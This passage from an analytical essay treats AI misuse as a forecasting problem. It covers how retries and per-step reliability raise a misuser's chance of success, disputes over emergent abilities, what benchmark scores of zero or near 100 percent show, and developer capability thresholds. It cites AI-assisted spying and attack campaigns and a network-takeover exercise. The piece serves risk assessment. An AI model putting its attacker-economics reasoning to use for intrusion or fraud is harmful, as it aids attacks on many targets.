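A misuser who can make 20 attempts becomes dangerous early. After about eight months, they have an even chance of at least one success, although a single attempt still fails more than 96 percent of the time. These odds hold only if failures do little to set the misuser back, the misuser can recognise a success, and the attempts don't all fail for the same reason. The last condition is the hardest to meet against a single target. A criminal with thousands of targets doesn't need it, because the agent will be able to handle some of them. The spying campaign that Anthropic reported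 and the PHP attacks both did harm at success rates of roughly one in ten to one in six.

Danger rises later than benchmarks suggest when a failure would do the user great harm and nobody can catch it in time. Benchmark tasks also tend to be easier than real ones. If the 33- to 41-fold gap that Naam found between benchmark-based and real-work horizons stays constant, real-work horizons lag by 18 or 19 months at the current doubling time. If they also grow more slowly, the lag keeps increasing. Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied, but four months is a short period. METR had earlier said it didn't know whether the gap was a constant factor or a difference in growth rates.

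These figures come from ordinary research work, and some of the standards that make such work hard don't apply to crime. An intruder's program needs to run only once, and no colleague has to maintain it. The argument for a lag also fails if the user can do similar harm in a way that requires less reliability. A group that can't rely on an agent to disable ten systems at once might have people check each step, or attack the systems one at a time.

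The danger from a user who needs ten successes in a row rises steeply in the fourth year, when the chance of achieving them goes from 11 to 72 percent. The climb from 10 to 90 percent still takes 19 months, long enough for a defender watching the right measure to respond. A large leap between models would leave less time. If a model released at the end of the third year were seven months ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview was in cyber capability, the chance would rise from 11 to 48 percent in a day. Harm across a whole population rises this sharply only if many users need about the same reliability and nothing else, such as a lack of money or of access to targets, holds them back.

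Danger that arrives early can also arrive suddenly. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts also takes about 19 months to rise from 10 to 90 percent, but it passes 50 percent three years before the chance of ten successes in a row does. A forecast of when harm will begin therefore has to specify whether the user needs one success or several in a row, as well as which model they are using.

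### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued over whether smooth progress can produce sudden abilities. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability by extrapolating the scores of smaller models. This worried safety researchers, because a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

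Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many sudden jumps in benchmark scores came from the scoring method. When a test requires an exact answer several tokens long, one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. If the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly from 50 to 90 percent, the chance of a fully correct five-token answer rises from 3 to 59 percent. The average number of wrong tokens changes much less dramatically, from 2.5 to 0.5. Small tests exaggerate the jump, because a model that is right 3 percent of the time will score zero on a 20-question test more than half the time.

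"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When only exact answers counted, the ability to solve problems with four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models. When the same answers were scored by the number of wrong digits, improvement was smooth. On a larger test, even the smallest models did better than chance on exact answers.

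Schaeffer and colleagues examined claimed cases of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92 percent of the cases appeared under two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only if the model ranked the right option first. For the LaMDA models, they replaced the multiple-choice rule with a score based on the probability the model gave to each option, and the jumps disappeared. They also created apparent jumps in image models by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

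The explanation that harsh scoring produces the jumps is convincing for many test results, but the jumps can still matter. Quanta Magazine reported other scientists' objections that the work does not fully dispel the idea of emergence. Some real outcomes are also all-or-nothing. A password with one wrong character doesn't open an account, and an intruder who completes 31 of 32 steps may leave with nothing. In those cases the all-or-nothing score measures what the user cares about, and a score that gives partial credit is useful mainly as a warning.

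Some thresholds also don't depend on how researchers score a model. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval problem that a language model can solve at a given level of difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers, the successive stages in which it processes text. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that smoother scores remove some jumps but not others. For example, training runs that differ only in their random starting point can fall into two groups, even though the average over many runs changes gradually. A developer might then be able to forecast the chance that its next model will have an ability, but not whether it will.

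When a jump comes from a chain of steps, a forecaster can predict it by measuring the reliability of each step. A 50-step attack succeeds half the time when each step is 98.6 percent reliable. At 90 percent per step, ten full attempts would almost certainly produce no successes, but a forecaster who recorded individual steps could see how much reliability the agent still lacked. In the AI Security Institute's network exercise, Claude Opus 4.6 never took over the network, and only the count of completed steps showed that it was already getting halfway.

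### Scores of zero and scores near 100

A score of zero is weak evidence that a model is safe. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Suppose a developer wants to show that a misuser with 100 independent attempts has less than a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The success rate per attempt must then be below about 0.1 percent. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 2,800 attempts without a success. A full-length attempt on the institute's network cost $85 with some earlier models, so at that price the test would cost about $240,000. A large developer could afford this, but ten runs would be too few to show that the success rate is that low.

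Even a single-attempt score above zero understates what a persistent misuser can do. METR estimated that 19 of its older software tasks would take people more than eight hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that Opus 4.6, usually given six runs per task, solved 14 of them at least once but only four every time. A user who could retry and recognise success would therefore have completed 74 percent of these tasks, compared with 21 percent for a user who needed every run to succeed.

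At the other end of the scale, a benchmark can fail to show a large fall in the failure rate. On a test of 100 tasks, a 99 percent reliable agent gets a perfect score 37 percent of the time, and a 99.9 percent reliable agent does so 90 percent of the time. Two successive models could therefore both score 100 even though the newer one fails a tenth as often. Yet the agent becomes useful in this range for the spy agency, or for anyone who needs hundreds of steps to go right.

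The margin of error on an ordinary benchmark shrinks as scores approach 100 percent, so a saturated test can look very precise. METR's intervals for time horizons widen instead, because an agent that completes nearly every available task could have almost any horizon beyond the length of those tasks. The interval for Opus 4.6 had an upper limit of 66 hours, which reflected the uncertainty in the evidence better than a score of 98 percent would have.

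### Thresholds in developers' policies

Some AI developers promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. Suppose a developer sets that level at a 50 percent success rate on a harmful task. On the trend in the table of misusers, a model reaches that level 20 months after someone with 20 attempts has an even chance of success, which is too late to guard against that person. The model also reaches it 16 months before someone who needs ten successes in a row has an even chance, and 41 months before the spy agency would use the agent, which is very early for the agency.

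A developer could instead specify the harm, the misuser's budget and the chance of at least one success within that budget. It would also have to say how much help the misuser gets from human experts, since a person who checks the agent's work can make up for low reliability. A claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous needs the same details. An agent that fails nine times in ten may be too unreliable for sabotage that allows only one attempt, but reliable enough for fraud attempted against thousands of people.

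Another approach defines the threshold by an observed effect, as Anthropic does for AI research in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company will have reached the threshold when two conditions hold. It must observe or expect its models' capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

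This definition does not require converting benchmark scores to reliability, because it is based on the result of the work, however often the agents fail. But the effect may already be under way when the company detects it, although the word "expect" allows the company to act earlier. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

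A METR investigation with access to Anthropic's internal data produced a central estimate of roughly twice the earlier rate of progress, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Since 2 lies well inside that range, the estimate can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the twofold threshold. The risk would hardly differ between 1.9 and 2.1, so the exact crossing matters mainly for the company's obligations.

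If the acceleration lasted and horizons began to double twice as fast, the waits of 24, 28 and 40 months forecast above would shrink to 12, 14 and 20. Published horizons do not clearly show such a change, since METR's latest doubling time is about the same as the one for 2025 alone. Anthropic's internal measure may be picking up progress that the public tasks miss, or the two may measure different things. Outsiders can't easily find out which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).
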